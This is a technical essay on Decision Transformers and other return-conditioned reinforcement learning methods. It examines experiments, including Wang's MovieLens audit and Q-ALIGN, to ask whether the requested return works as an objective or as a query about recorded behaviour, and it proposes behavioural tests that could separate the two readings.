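The drop at 0.8 is consistent with the objective reading, because a planner told to exceed 0.8 would also choose the volatile action every time. The threshold of 0.5 is more informative, even though it improves the average, because a planner told to exceed 0.5 would take the steady action in every episode, not just 71% of them.

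### Where the optimisation takes place

Russo's improved policy, $\pi_{+}(a\mid s)$, has no input for a target. A developer who only wants wins can discard the lost games, train a network on the rest and repeat. If the training is exact, this network chooses the same actions as a return-conditioned network trained on all the games and conditioned on a win. Its weights reflect a lot of selection for winning, but it has no conditioning input that could hold an objective.

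Russo shows that if the developer collects new episodes after every small adjustment of the weights, repeated success conditioning becomes REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that directly increases the success rate. Optimisation during training therefore does not by itself make the input an objective. When a network does have a target input, the proofs explain why certain actions became likely for a given target, but either a lookup table or a planner could produce those actions.

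Behaviour can't show whether the requested return is the network's objective when the guarantee of Brandfonbrener and colleagues holds exactly. If the environment is deterministic, the data give some coverage of the target, and the target is consistent, then every action the perfectly trained network takes is on a course that ends with the requested return. A planner that aims for that return also stays on such a course. If two routes both return 5 and the players took one of them 99% of the time, the network will take that route equally often, but a planner has no reason to avoid it and could break the tie in the same proportions.

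## What happens when the requested return is changed

The second premise of the argument for a separable goal is that changing the input while the weights stay fixed redirects the network to the new result. Researchers can test this by training one network, requesting a range of returns, and comparing each request with the return the network achieves.

Benchmark scores don't test it, because each score usually comes from a single high target. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the target return as "a behavioural target" and rests the empirical case for the Decision Transformer on scores of this kind. But a network with no target input can earn similar ones. Chen and colleagues used plain behaviour cloning on only the best 10% of the recorded steps, ranked by the return of their episodes. On eight sets of data from simulated robots, the cloned policies averaged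 56.7 and the Decision Transformers 56.1, where 100 is an expert's score. (In the Atari game Breakout, cloning the best tenth did far worse, at 28.5 against 267.5.)

### The first curves

Chen and colleagues also plotted achieved returns against target returns for four Atari games and four simulated robots. The robot data were "medium-replay" sets, which contain everything an ordinary reinforcement learning agent recorded while training to a middling level, so the episodes vary widely in quality.

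On all eight tasks, the targets and the achieved returns were highly correlated. They matched almost perfectly in Pong and in the robot tasks HalfCheetah and Walker. Chen and colleagues don't claim such a match for the other five tasks, and a high correlation is a much weaker result. If targets of 10, 20 and 30 lead to returns of 60, 65 and 70, the correlation is perfect even though every return misses its target by at least 40.

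"Decision Transformer" reports that in Seaquest the requested return could exceed that of the best recorded episode, and takes this as a sign that the network can sometimes extrapolate. Bayes' rule gives no answer for a return that never occurred, so success would depend on how the network generalises. It might work out how to earn more, or it might simply continue a trend, such as firing more often when the requested return is higher. The plotted Seaquest scores are also low, ranging from 0 to about 3 on a scale where a professional player scores 100.

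### Four results that can pass for a working input

Someone who reports that "the input works" could have seen any of several things. Suppose that a user requests returns of 20, 50 and 80 from the same network:

| Outcome | Achieved returns | Is premise 2 true? |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 45, 45, 45, with the same actions | No |
| Response unrelated to reward | 45, 45, 45, with different actions | Not for the requested result |
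| Right direction | 55, 65, 75 | In part |
| Match | 20, 50, 80 | Yes, over this range |

A network whose return doesn't change with the target can still seem accurate if a user tries only one target. With a target of 50, for example, a return of 45 might look like a near match. Trying a wider range of targets would show that the return doesn't depend on the target, so the second premise of the argument from swapping is false. The network could still have a goal, though, if training had fixed one in its weights that no input can change.

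If changing the requested return changes a system's actions but not its reward, a demonstration can look impressive even though the user gets the same result. The requested number is selecting some feature of the behaviour that happened to accompany it in the recorded data.

If the achieved return rises and falls with the requested return, the user can ask for more or less. That may be all a user needs, but it doesn't establish the premise, because the requested number doesn't specify which result will follow. A chess program's strength setting also lets the user raise or lower performance, so it would pass the same test.

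Only a match over a range of targets fully supports the premise. But the lookup table for the corridor would also match, so concluding that the goal is separate from the knowledge still requires other evidence.

### Later measurements on simulated robots

Tanaka, Abe and colleagues measured the gap between requested and achieved returns more systematically in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024). For each dataset, they requested seven evenly spaced returns in the range from the bottom 5% to the top 5% of returns in the data. They trained three networks per dataset and ran each one for 100 episodes per target. The table gives the Decision Transformer's average absolute error, on a scale where the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100. The "medium" data come from a single middling policy, and the "medium-expert" data add an equal amount from an expert.

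| Robot | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 23.2 | 22.0 | 37.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 7.2 | 17.0 | 36.9 |
| Hopper | 12.2 | 12.9 | 16.3 |
| Walker | 8.1 | 17.2 | 23.6 |

If a policy's returns didn't depend on the target, its average error over the seven targets would be at least 28.6, the error from always returning 50. Ten of the twelve errors are lower, so in those cases the target must have affected the return. The two higher errors, for Ant and HalfCheetah on medium data, could mean that the target had no effect, but a policy can also respond to the target and still miss it by a lot.

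In Atari, the errors were 20.4 for Pong, 21.8 for Breakout, 42.5 for Seaquest and 184.1 for Qbert. Tanaka and colleagues define the error for each episode, while Chen and colleagues averaged the returns for each target before comparing them with it. The Pong error can therefore be consistent with the near-perfect match that Chen and colleagues found. For example, if the target is 50 and half the episodes return 30 and half return 70, the average matches the target perfectly but the error is 20.

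Tanaka and colleagues examined Ant with medium-replay data more closely. The return-to-go fell in an almost straight line and ended far below zero for every target they plotted. The network kept collecting reward at the same pace after reaching the requested total. They conclude that its actions were largely independent of the falling return-to-go. The error was 23.2 rather than 28.6 or more, so the initial target must have had some effect, but reaching it did not make the robot stop. A policy that aimed for a particular total would have a reason to stop there. However, a large negative return-to-go may be unlike anything in the recordings, in which case the network had no examples of what to do next.

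An experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that the countdown matters little at high targets too. They withheld all rewards until the last step, so the target stayed constant throughout the episode. The Decision Transformer's score for Hopper on medium-replay data fell only from 82.7 to 78.5.

To explain the weak response, Tanaka and colleagues point to the transformer's attention scores, which set how much each item in the sequence contributes to the next calculation. In the first layer, the current state drew mostly on other states and very little on the returns. This evidence is indirect, because an item with a small score can still have a strong effect. A redesigned network provides better evidence. It gives the returns their own attention layer, and it cut the error for Ant from 23.2 to 3.5 on the same recordings, so those recordings contained enough information to follow the target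 much more closely.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decision ConvFormer*, replaced the return inputs with zeros at run time in networks trained on the medium data for Hopper. The Decision Transformer's score dropped only slightly, whereas the score of their own network, which uses simple filters in place of attention, fell by more than 40%. If the Decision Transformer had treated the zeros as a request for a return of zero, its score should have collapsed.

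### The disagreement over HalfCheetah

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* reports the strongest negative result. Several networks of this type showed almost no sensitivity to the target return in HalfCheetah, one of the three tasks for which Chen and colleagues had reported an almost perfect match between target and achieved returns.

The newer tests used target returns across the benchmark's whole range, in steps of 100 points of raw reward, with 30 episodes per target. The error is the root mean square of the difference between target and actual returns, which gives large misses extra weight. Many targets were higher than any return in the weaker data sets, so a network could score badly either because its returns didn't respond to the target or because they rose with the target only up to a ceiling.

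We can estimate both cases. Suppose that the targets run evenly from 0 to 100 on the normalised scale, and that the ceiling is about the Decision Transformer's usual top score, which is 43 on the medium data and 37 on the medium-replay data. The last two columns are our own arithmetic:

| HalfCheetah data | Measured error | Always scoring at the ceiling | Perfect tracking up to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
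| Medium | 29.2 | 29.7 | 24.8 |
| Medium-replay | 30.9 | 31.7 | 28.9 |

On the medium data, the measured error is close to that of a policy whose score never changes. On the medium-replay data, the two possibilities differ by less than 3 points and the measurement falls between them, so the error alone does little to distinguish them. However, Tanaka and colleagues' error of 7.2 on that data, for targets within the recorded range, is strong evidence that the network does respond there. The evidence that the network nearly ignores the requested return in HalfCheetah is therefore strongest for the medium data. Those recordings come from a single policy, so they contain few contrasts between good and bad play from which a network could learn what the requested return means.

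The same tests show that a high score is little evidence that the network follows the requested return. One variant, QT, also trains the network towards actions with high value estimates from a second network. On the medium-expert data for Walker, QT's top score was 112.6, compared with 108.1 for the Decision Transformer, but its tracking error was 63.7, compared with 18.9. A policy that scored about 107 whatever the user requested would have the same error. If QT has anything like an objective, it is in the weights, and the user can't replace it by requesting a different return.

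Requests above the recorded returns also give mixed results. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) reports a test that removed the best episodes from the Hopper and Walker data before training. The Decision Transformer's returns often differed from the requested ones where the remaining data was sparse. Kim and colleagues raised the target well above the training data and found that the Decision Transformer handled this much less well than their own network. For their main results on simulated robots, they tried six targets, up to 20 times the usual one, and reported the best score. The robot couldn't achieve a return as high as the largest target, so that target could only serve to push the network towards higher returns.

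### An audit of film recommendations

In all these tests, the network acted and the researchers measured the reward. Companies that recommend films or products often can't experiment so freely, so they may instead change the target return in old records and see how the predictions change. Wang (2026), in *Auditing Return Conditioning as a Control Knob*, examined what such a test can establish.

Wang trained small Decision Transformers on MovieLens, a collection of 25 million film ratings, to predict the genre of the next film a user watched. Each network received the user's last 20 steps. The return at each step was the sum of the user's next 20 ratings, scaled so that five stars counted as 1. Wang compared a low target return of 9.7 with a high one of 17.7, or averages of about 2.4 and 4.4 stars per film.

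The first of Wang's four checks varies how many of the 20 return values the tester overwrites with the target, starting from the most recent. Crime films showed the largest response of any genre:

| Return values overwritten | Change in the predicted share of crime films (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +1.8 |
| 5 | +12.3 |
| 10 | +19.9 |
| 15 | +22.7 |
| 20 | +23.6 |

Changing only the current value, which Wang regards as the closest approximation to a decision made now, changed the share by 1.8 points on average, and by between 0.8 and 3.1 points in the three training runs. The last row alone would suggest powerful control, but it comes from overwriting all 20 values, which replaces a user's history with one in which the requested return is the same at every step.

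The one-value test has its own problem, however, because it can create sequences that could never occur in the recordings. When the window moves forward one step, one rating drops out and another enters, so the return can change by at most 1. It could not fall from 15 to 9.7, for example. A row of 20 equal values could occur if a user gave every film four stars, but it would contradict most users' actual ratings. Wang acknowledges that the tests vary both how consistent the values are with one another and how far they are from the real data. The small effect of one value might therefore mean that the network gives the current request little weight, or that the 19 conflicting values outweighed it.

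A second check was to train the same network without return values. It predicted the right genre 22.0% of the time, compared with 22.1% for the network that had them. The returns therefore added almost nothing to accuracy, even though they were calculated in hindsight and included the rating of the film the network had to predict.

For the third check, Wang shuffled the return values within each user's history before training, so the network received the same numbers attached to the wrong steps. Overwriting all 20 values then changed the share of crime films by only 2.1 points. This rules out the explanation that any unusual row of numbers would have produced the large shift. The original network had learned that certain genres tend to accompany high future ratings, as the query reading predicts.

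In the last check, Wang tested whether a higher target leads to better-liked films, using ratings from the cases in which the network's top prediction was the genre the user actually watched. Raising the current target from low to high moved the average rating from 3.558 to 3.562 stars. The response in MovieLens may therefore be unrelated to reward, but this has not been proven. Wang ran this check only with a single value overwritten, where the genres hardly changed either, so it is unknown whether the 23.6-point shift would have come with higher ratings.

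On a second dataset, of ratings of Japanese animation, overwriting all 20 return values changed no genre's share by more than 0.3 percentage points. This may be because the returns were largely redundant. A simple model could predict 74% of their variation from the rest of the input, compared with 34% for MovieLens. But the records had no dates, so their order in the file was used as a substitute for viewing order.

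Wang cautions that the networks predicted genres from a log and never recommended anything, and that the log has no ratings for films users didn't watch. Each prediction was also a single calculation, not part of a loop that subtracts rewards from a target. Wang chose the crime genre after exploratory tests and calls the effect sizes descriptive. The audit therefore can't show that a recommender in use would fail to respond, but it does show that changing targets in old records, without checks of this kind, is poor evidence that the target controls the reward.

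### Whether older return values should matter

*Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* argues that the network should need only the latest return value. Because the loop subtracts each reward from the target, $R_{t-1}-R_t=r_{t-1}$. A sequence of values therefore contains the same information as the past rewards plus the latest value:

$$(R_{t-2},\,R_{t-1},\,R_t)\;\Longleftrightarrow\;(r_{t-2},\,r_{t-1},\,R_t)$$

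For example, the values 5, 4 and 4 show that the network received rewards of 1 and 0 and has 4 still to collect. Under standard assumptions, past observations and actions contain all the information about the present situation needed for a good decision, so the past rewards add nothing.

The paper allows for exceptions, such as tasks in which a reward reveals something that the observations don't. The query reading suggests another, because the argument is about what a system needs to choose well, while the network is trained to predict what the recorded players did. If those players changed tactics after a disappointing reward that the observations don't show, past rewards would help to predict their next action.

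In one network, the transformer receives only observations and actions, and the latest return value rescales its output just before the network predicts an action. The network's average score over nine sets of robot data was 82.6, compared with 75.0 for the standard Decision Transformer. Most of the difference came from a few tasks. The score for Hopper on medium data rose from 68.3 to 99.4, while the score for HalfCheetah on medium data rose only from 42.5 to 43.0.

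A simpler version kept the standard network but blocked all return values except the latest, and it averaged 75.3. Removing the old values did no harm, which supports the claim that they are redundant. But it brought almost no benefit, so the paper's further claim that the redundancy impairs performance has much weaker support. The improvement probably came from the new way of feeding in the latest value. These scores all measure high performance, so they don't show whether requesting a low return would produce one.

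In the sliding puzzle 2048, all three versions averaged 0.93 out of a possible 1. This is surprising because Paster and colleagues had found that a Decision Transformer trained on the same data won only about 60% of the time. The newer versions may have done better because they always take the action with the highest predicted probability. In the gambling task, this rule would make a network with a one-in-three chance of gambling under equal shares never gamble, and it would make the network gamble every time if 90% of the data were gambles.

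At first sight, Wang's results contradict the claim of redundancy, since the older values accounted for most of the response on MovieLens. But Wang used a sliding window of 20 ratings, for which the difference between neighbouring values is

$$R_{t-1}-R_t=r_{t-1}-r_{t+19}$$

The last term is a future rating. The older values therefore contain information about how the user's future ratings are spread over time, and the argument for redundancy doesn't apply to them.

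The distinction matters when a user changes the target during an episode. If a user of a standard Decision Transformer chooses a different target at the start, every return value in the later inputs shifts by the same amount. If the user changes it halfway through, the earlier values still reflect the old target. The decoupled network never receives those earlier values, so they can't interfere with the new target. But it still receives its own earlier actions. If the robot has been walking slowly to meet a low target, and the recorded players who walked slowly usually continued to do so, those actions can keep it slow after the user asks for a higher return.

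## Training methods that tie the target to expected results

A return-conditioned policy with a target of 1 sometimes gambles because its training data label every lucky gamble with a 1. Some training methods instead tie the target to the average results of actions. Networks trained this way follow their targets much more closely. This could mean that the target has become an objective, or only that it is now a better query.

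### ESPER: replacing returns with group averages

Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, sorts the recorded episodes into groups and labels each episode with the average return of its group instead of its own return. In the gambling task, if the gambles form one group and the safe choices another, every gamble gets the label −2.5, including the lucky ones, and every safe choice gets the label 1. A network trained on these labels always takes the safe action when given a target of 1.

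Bayes' rule still describes this network, but now that no gamble has the label 1, the share of gambles in the data doesn't affect which action the network takes. It takes the safe action whether the recorded players gambled 10% or 90% of the time. A policy with the target as its objective would do the same, but this network still only predicts recorded behaviour.

The method depends on good groups. If the program put the lucky gambles together with the safe choices, that group would average 1 and the problem would return. ESPER therefore looks for groups that carry no information about luck, in three phases:

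1. One network reads each episode and assigns it to a group. A second network predicts the recorded actions from the state and the group, and a third predicts the next state from the history, the action and the group. Training adjusts the groups to help the action predictions and spoil the state predictions.
2. Another network learns the average return of each group.
3. A policy trains in the usual way, with these averages in place of the returns.

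The loss for the groups in the first phase is

$$L=-c_1\log p(a_t\mid s_t,g)+c_2\log p(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t,g)$$

where $g$ is the group, $h_t$ is the history up to and including the present state, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are weights. If the next state shows whether a gamble has won, a group of winners makes that state easier to predict, so training breaks the group up. With the second term alone, a single group for all episodes would be ideal because it reveals nothing. The first term favours groups that separate different ways of playing.

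Paster and colleagues also prove which results such training can reliably achieve. They call a result $z$ consistently achievable if a policy that receives $z$ as its input always ends up with $z$. For a perfectly trained policy that sees the whole history, and a result that occurs in the recordings, this is true exactly when

$$p(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)=p(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t,z)$$

In other words, learning that an episode ended in $z$ must not change the probability of any next state. The corridor always meets this condition because nothing there depends on chance. In the gambling task, learning that a gamble returned 1 raises the probability of a win from 50% to 100%, so a return of 1 fails the condition.

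An earlier draft by Paster and colleagues claimed this for policies that see only the present state. *Dichotomy of Control* refutes the claim with an example like a road with two forks. One group contains the routes left-left and right-right, and the other contains the two mixed routes. A policy that has no record of its first turn will go each way half the time at both forks, so a request for the first group produces a mixed route half the time. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem, but report that policies without memory work well in practice.

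The theorem applies to groups but not to their averages. A user who enters −2.5 gets a gamble that pays either 1 or −6. The input now represents an expected return, which the user can get only as an average over many episodes.

With ESPER's labels, the plain network's best score (maximum 1) rose from −0.05 to 1.0 in Gambling, from 0.24 to 0.99 in Connect Four and from 0.56 to 0.81 in 2048. With a transformer, the researchers could also change the target to make the policy win or lose Connect Four, or to vary its win rate in 2048 between 30% and 80%. The plain networks learned from the same recordings in both cases, so misleading labels probably caused much of the earlier failure. The Decision Transformer comparison is less clear because the paper gives its best Connect Four score as 0.8 in one place and no more than 0.2 in another.

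Group averages can also help when weaker players spoil opening A. If the groups separate opening A with the right follow-up (labelled 1), opening A without it (labelled 0) and opening B (labelled 0.4), a target of 1 always selects opening A. Plain conditioning on a win selects it only 20% of the time.

### Dichotomy of Control: removing luck from the input

*Dichotomy of Control* replaces the return with a learned code $z$, a list of 128 numbers that summarises what happens over the next several steps of a recording. The policy learns to predict the recorded actions from the history and this code, under two constraints:

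$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t;z\mid h_t,a_t)=0,\qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1};z\mid h_t,a_t)=0$$

Mutual information (MI) measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The code may reveal which actions a player was about to take, but given the history and the action, it must reveal nothing more about the reward or the next state. In practice, training penalises violations of this constraint but does not rule them out.

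ESPER doesn't constrain rewards, so luck that affects only the reward can still influence its groups. It also merges different ways of playing that have the same average result. If a coastal route and a mountain route both average 5, a target of 5 corresponds to a mixture of the two, whereas separate codes can distinguish them.

A person can't usefully set the code's 128 numbers by hand, so a program chooses them. Before the first action, it draws many candidate codes, estimates the return for each with a learned value function $V(z)$, and passes the code with the highest estimate to the policy. The paper proves that $V(z)$ equals the policy's true average return if the constraints hold, training is perfect, and the recordings match the true probabilities of each reward and next state.

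The selection step contains the aim of a high return. A developer could replace "highest estimate" with "estimate closest to 5" and use the same policy for the new aim without retraining. This comes closer to a replaceable goal than anything in a standard Decision Transformer, but the selection step is outside the policy, which only reproduces what players with a given code did.

One test used a choice like the earlier one, where the better action is so rare in the data that return conditioning picks it only half the time. The researchers varied the better action's share of the data from 10% to 50%, and the new method came close to the best possible result at every share they tried. They also tested it on a frozen-lake task in which the agent sometimes slips sideways. When 70% of the recorded actions were random, the Decision Transformer had little advantage over plain behaviour cloning,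 but the new method still performed reasonably well. The researchers acknowledge that their method falls short at stitching.

Neither method helps if the recorded players had information that the network lacks. In the example with the two boxes and the button, the recorded average is 1 for opening a box and 0.8 for pressing the button. With a target of 1, a perfectly trained ESPER policy always opens a box and wins half the time. The selection step in *Dichotomy of Control* leads to the same choice. Plain return conditioning wins 63% of the time, so removing luck from the labels makes the result worse. The guarantee doesn't apply because the recordings don't reflect the true odds for a player who can't see into the boxes.

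### Q-ALIGN: penalising requests in the wrong order

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* keeps the ordinary target return and adds a penalty. The method, Q-ALIGN, also trains a value function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the future reward after action $a$ in state $s$. During training, the program runs the policy twice on each recorded sequence, once with the recorded returns-to-go and once with all of them shifted by a random amount $\delta$. The higher request should lead to an action with at least as high a value. If it doesn't, the policy pays a penalty:

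$$L_{\text{align}}=\sum_i \mathbb{1}_i\,\bigl|Q(s_i,\hat a_i^{\,\delta})-Q(s_i,\hat a_i)\bigr|,\qquad L=L_{\text{SL}}+\lambda L_{\text{align}}$$

Here $\hat a_i$ and $\hat a_i^{\,\delta}$ are the policy's actions for the original and the shifted request, and $\mathbb{1}_i$ is 1 if their values are in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. $L_{\text{SL}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the recordings, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

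If a request for 3,000 leads to an action with a value of 40, and a request for 4,000 leads to one with a value of 35, the penalty is 5. If the second action's value is 45, or even 400, there is no penalty. The penalty discourages higher requests from leading to lower-valued actions, but it doesn't specify what value any request should lead to.

The value function trains alongside the policy. The program estimates an action's value from what the policy would do next if the request were higher than the recorded one by a fixed offset, so the estimates describe better play than the recordings contain. Opening A would be worth about 0.1 without the offset, because so few recorded players find the right follow-up, but it is worth 1 with a large offset because the policy then finds it. The paper proves that, under idealised conditions, a large offset leads to the best value function that the recorded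 actions allow.

Q-ALIGN reduced the average tracking error across nine robot datasets to 9.0, from 21.4 for the Decision Transformer. It also raised the average top score from 76 to 95. In HalfCheetah, where earlier networks had barely responded to the target, the error fell from 29.2 to 12.4 on the medium data and from 19.8 to 1.2 on the medium-expert data. The redesigned network of Tanaka and colleagues still had lower errors than Q-ALIGN on two of the three Hopper datasets.

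Most of the improvement came from the penalty. On its own, it reduced the average error to 12.8, while a change to the architecture reduced it only to 19.3. The paper's theoretical explanation is that ordering the actions leaves fewer policies to choose from. With 10 actions and 10 targets, there are ten billion ways to assign actions in a state, but only 92,378 respect the order. However, the error bound depends on the fourth root of the logarithm of the number of possible assignments, so it shrinks by only about 16% in this example, while the measured error fell by more than half.

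The method also needs a good value function. When the researchers stopped updating $Q$ after its initial training, the average error on the medium data rose from 9.2 to 28.0, mostly because robots with low targets fell over in the first few steps. In mazes that give a reward only at the goal, the value estimates matched the actual returns poorly, and the scores were mixed.

### The transfer to running speeds

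In HalfCheetah, the reward is the robot's forward speed minus a penalty for its movements, so requesting a higher reward made the robot run faster. The researchers used this to control its speed in another task, HalfCheetah-vel, where the speed term of the reward is $-|v-v_{\text{target}}|$. A robot with a target speed of 2 loses reward if it runs at 1 or at 3. They did not retrain the network, which had learned only from the original reward.

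The network had no input for speed, so the researchers had to find which return to request for each target speed. They tried 40 requests for the slowest target speed and 40 for the fastest, kept the best of each, and interpolated between those two for other speeds. During each run, the program kept subtracting the old reward from the request.

Q-ALIGN averaged −142.3 over episodes of 200 steps, or about −0.7 per step. The Decision Transformer averaged −764.6 with the same procedure. Systems trained on the speed task itself averaged between −273.6 and −38.6. For faster targets, between 4 and 10, Q-ALIGN had the best average of the transferred networks, but several others did better at a speed of 6 and one did better at 7.

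The result is strong evidence of fine control over the level of the old reward. It does not show that the network adopted a new goal, because the researchers found by trial and error which return produced each speed. If the task had rewarded the robot for jumping, there might have been no return that produced a given speed.

### A target level or a dial

The input in Q-ALIGN may have become a real target level, so that a request for 50 makes the network aim for 50. Or the network may always treat more reward as better, with the input setting how far it pursues that fixed objective.

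The tracking results support the first interpretation, but the error alone is weak evidence about whether the network aims for levels above the usual range or simply switches to its best behaviour. On the HalfCheetah medium data, Q-ALIGN's top score was 65.3. If it had matched every request up to that score and stayed there for higher ones, the error would have been about 11.8, close to the measured 12.4. If it had matched requests only up to 43, the Decision Transformer's usual top score, and then jumped straight to 65.3, we calculate that the error would have been about 13.3.

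Q-ALIGN's training loss supports reading the target as a dial rather than as an objective. Under the objective reading, the value of an action, $V_R(s,a)$, depends on the target $R$, but Q-ALIGN's value function, $Q(s,a)$, does not include the target. If one action leads to an expected return of 80 and another to 50, $Q$ ranks the first higher even when the user asks for 50. Only the imitation loss holds the network to the lower level, by training it to copy what players did before returns of about 50. A target in the middle of the range therefore still works as a query about what players did before similar returns.

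The paper proves that a sufficiently large requested return leads the network to choose the action with the highest value under $Q$. The proof assumes that the recordings contain every action in every state, that $Q$ is fixed, and that the network reproduces the recorded actions. It also uses a simplified penalty that counts violations of the ordering without measuring their size. When the request exceeds every recorded return, the network has no examples to imitate and only the ordering constrains it. It satisfies the ordering fully by choosing an action with a value at least as high as any other. In this limit, the choice depends on the action's expected consequences and no longer on how common the action was in the recordings, but those consequences are judged by $Q$, not by their distance from the requested number.

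Cruise control set to 50 slows the car if a hill carries it to 60. An accelerator held halfway down may also produce 50 on a flat road, but it doesn't correct for the hill. Q-ALIGN's network resembles the accelerator, but the loop around it can supply some of the correction. When the robot earns reward faster than expected, the loop subtracts that reward from the request, and a network that responds to requests in the right order will then tend towards less rewarding actions. The network and the loop together could therefore hold a target level even if the network alone can only turn reward up or down. This may explain how a penalty on order alone can produce such close tracking.

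The value function $Q$ shaped the weights during training, but the robot uses only the policy to choose actions when it runs. A developer who wants a different aim has to train again, because there is no $Q$ to replace at run time. In *Dichotomy of Control*, the developer could change the selection rule instead.

### When the input defines success

A value function can also tie the policy to the requested level itself. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between the target and the chosen action's expected return, relative to the uncertainty of that return. In the version that treats shortfalls and excesses equally, an action worth 80 is penalised more than an equally uncertain action worth 40 when the target is 50. Q-ALIGN's value function ranks the action worth 80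 higher. Wang and colleagues also allow a setting that penalises shortfalls more than excesses, which makes the input more like a dial again. Their network also learns to imitate the recorded actions, so the penalty is only one influence on its choices.

A policy trained with rewards for reaching a named place has the input in its standard of success from the start. Paster and colleagues describe a general form of this objective:

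$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{z,\,\tau\sim\pi_z}\left[D(I(\tau),z)\right]$$

The program draws a goal $z$, the policy acts, and $D$ measures how far the result $I(\tau)$ is from the goal. For a named place, $D$ could be 0 if the robot ends there and 1 otherwise. Walking to the harbour then succeeds when the input is "harbour" and fails when it is "station". No single ranking of places could replace $D$, because the best place changes with the request.

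The same form works for returns, with $D$ as the squared difference between the target return and the achieved return. In the gambling task, a target of 1 makes the safe action best, and a target of −6 makes the gamble best. At −2.5 the two actions tie, because both possible results, 1 and −6, miss the target by 3.5. ESPER's network would always gamble at that target, because −2.5 is the gamble's average return. Q-ALIGN's value function would rank the safe action higher whatever the target.

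This makes an objective more plausible for the named-place policy than for Q-ALIGN, although the finished policy may still have only memorised its routes.

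## Behavioural tests that could tell a query from an objective

The query reading and the objective reading often predict the same action, so a useful test has to create a situation where their predictions differ. The objective reading's prediction depends on which objective the input is supposed to specify. Someone has to name that objective before the test, because almost any action serves some objective.

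### Stating the candidate objective

Suppose the gambling task has three actions, equally common in the recordings. The safe action always pays 1. A small gamble pays 1 or −6 with equal probability, and a large gamble pays 5 or −15. The table shows what three candidate objectives and a pure query predict:

| Reading | Request of 1 | Request of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average return | Safe | Safe |
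| Exactly the requested return, as often as possible | Safe | Large gamble |
| Smallest average miss | Safe | Safe |
| Query | Safe ⅔, small gamble ⅓ | Large gamble |

When the request is 5, only the large gamble can return that amount. A system whose objective is a return of exactly 5 should take it, so taking it is not evidence that the request is a query. It is evidence against the other two objectives, maximising average return and minimising the average distance from the request. The safe action has the highest average return and misses 5 by only 4, while the large gamble misses by 10 on average.

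When the requested return is 1, the safe action is best under all three objectives. A system that often takes the small gamble is therefore not maximising its average return or its chance of getting a return of exactly 1.

The candidate objective has to be stated before the test, because anyone can fit an objective to any behaviour afterwards. Otherwise, a defender could reply that the network has some other objective, such as a return of 1 with some risk along the way. The candidate should also include an allowance for error, since a planner that makes mistakes might sometimes gamble, though in fewer than half of its episodes when the only alternative is the safe action.

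From here on, the candidate is "return exactly the requested amount as often as possible", unless we name another one.

### Test 1: change how common an action is

The experimenter keeps the environment and the request the same and changes only the recordings. Copying or deleting whole episodes makes one action more common without changing what usually follows it. For a choice between actions $a$ and $b$, we can then fit a line across several versions of the data:

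$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s,R)}{\pi(b\mid s,R)}=k\,\log\frac{\beta(a\mid s)}{\beta(b\mid s)}+c$$

Here $\pi$ is the network's policy and $\beta$ is the behaviour policy. Bayes' rule gives $k=1$ for a pure query, so making gambles nine times as common relative to safe choices multiplies the network's odds of gambling by nine. A pure objective has $k=0$. A value in between would suggest that both frequency and consequences affect the choice.

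If the recordings contain only three examples of an action, a planner might avoid it too, because it can't tell what the action does. This is the main confound, so every version of the data needs enough examples of the rarest action.

Nobody appears to have measured $k$ for a return-conditioned policy, but some experiments come close. Brandfonbrener and colleagues made two sets of recordings in a maze with a wall. In the easy set, some episodes went upwards from the start, and others went from the left side to the goal. A plain return-conditioned network, asked for a higher return than any in the recordings, followed the usual upward movement until it reached a place where the recordings led to the goal. In the hard set, most episodes moved right from the start, and the network failed. The researchers conclude that it succeeded on the easy set by defaulting to the usual behaviour in the recordings.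 This fits the query reading, although ordinary generalisation errors could also explain it, because the requested return was outside the recordings.

Other studies changed the recordings less selectively. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained the same kind of network on three datasets for a simulated walking robot. When the requested return was above the recorded returns, the network performed reliably with two of the datasets, but its performance fell quickly with the third, which consisted mostly of poor episodes. *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026) used a Decision Transformer to speed emergency vehicles through traffic. Removing the random episodes from the data lengthened the journey from 138.2 to 157.8 seconds at a low requested return and hardly changed it at a high one.

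These results show that the meaning of a request depends on the recordings. But removing random episodes also removes information about what unusual actions do, so a planner might also have behaved differently.

### Test 2: offer a sure and a lucky route to the same return

This test uses the gambling task with a request of 1 and needs only one dataset. If the request is a query, the system chooses the lucky route in proportion to that route's share of the episodes that returned 1, whereas under any of the three candidate objectives it chooses the sure route.

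This test has the clearest results of the seven. Paster and colleagues' Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 at best, whatever return they requested, although a value-based method learned the safe action from the same recordings.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the general problem as a different aim. It says that in a stochastic environment, a high request favours actions with a high upper tail, meaning good results in lucky cases, over actions with a high average. That explains the large gamble at a request of 5, but not the small gamble, which never returns more than the safe action.

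Always executing the network's most probable action would confound this test. A network that gives gambling a one-in-three chance would then never gamble, so it would appear to pass. The experimenter should record the probabilities themselves, or use data in which most players gambled.

Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a network trained with ESPER's group averages also passes.

### Test 3: request a low return

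Requesting a high level can't distinguish a system that aims for the requested level from one that always tries to get more. Requesting a low level can, but only if there is a way to reach that level deliberately.

Suppose a robot can pick up coins with either of two grippers. The steady gripper always picks up two. The shaky gripper grabs at four coins and gets each one half the time, so it picks up exactly two in 37.5% of episodes. The recorded players used the steady gripper 10% of the time. A user now requests a return of 2.

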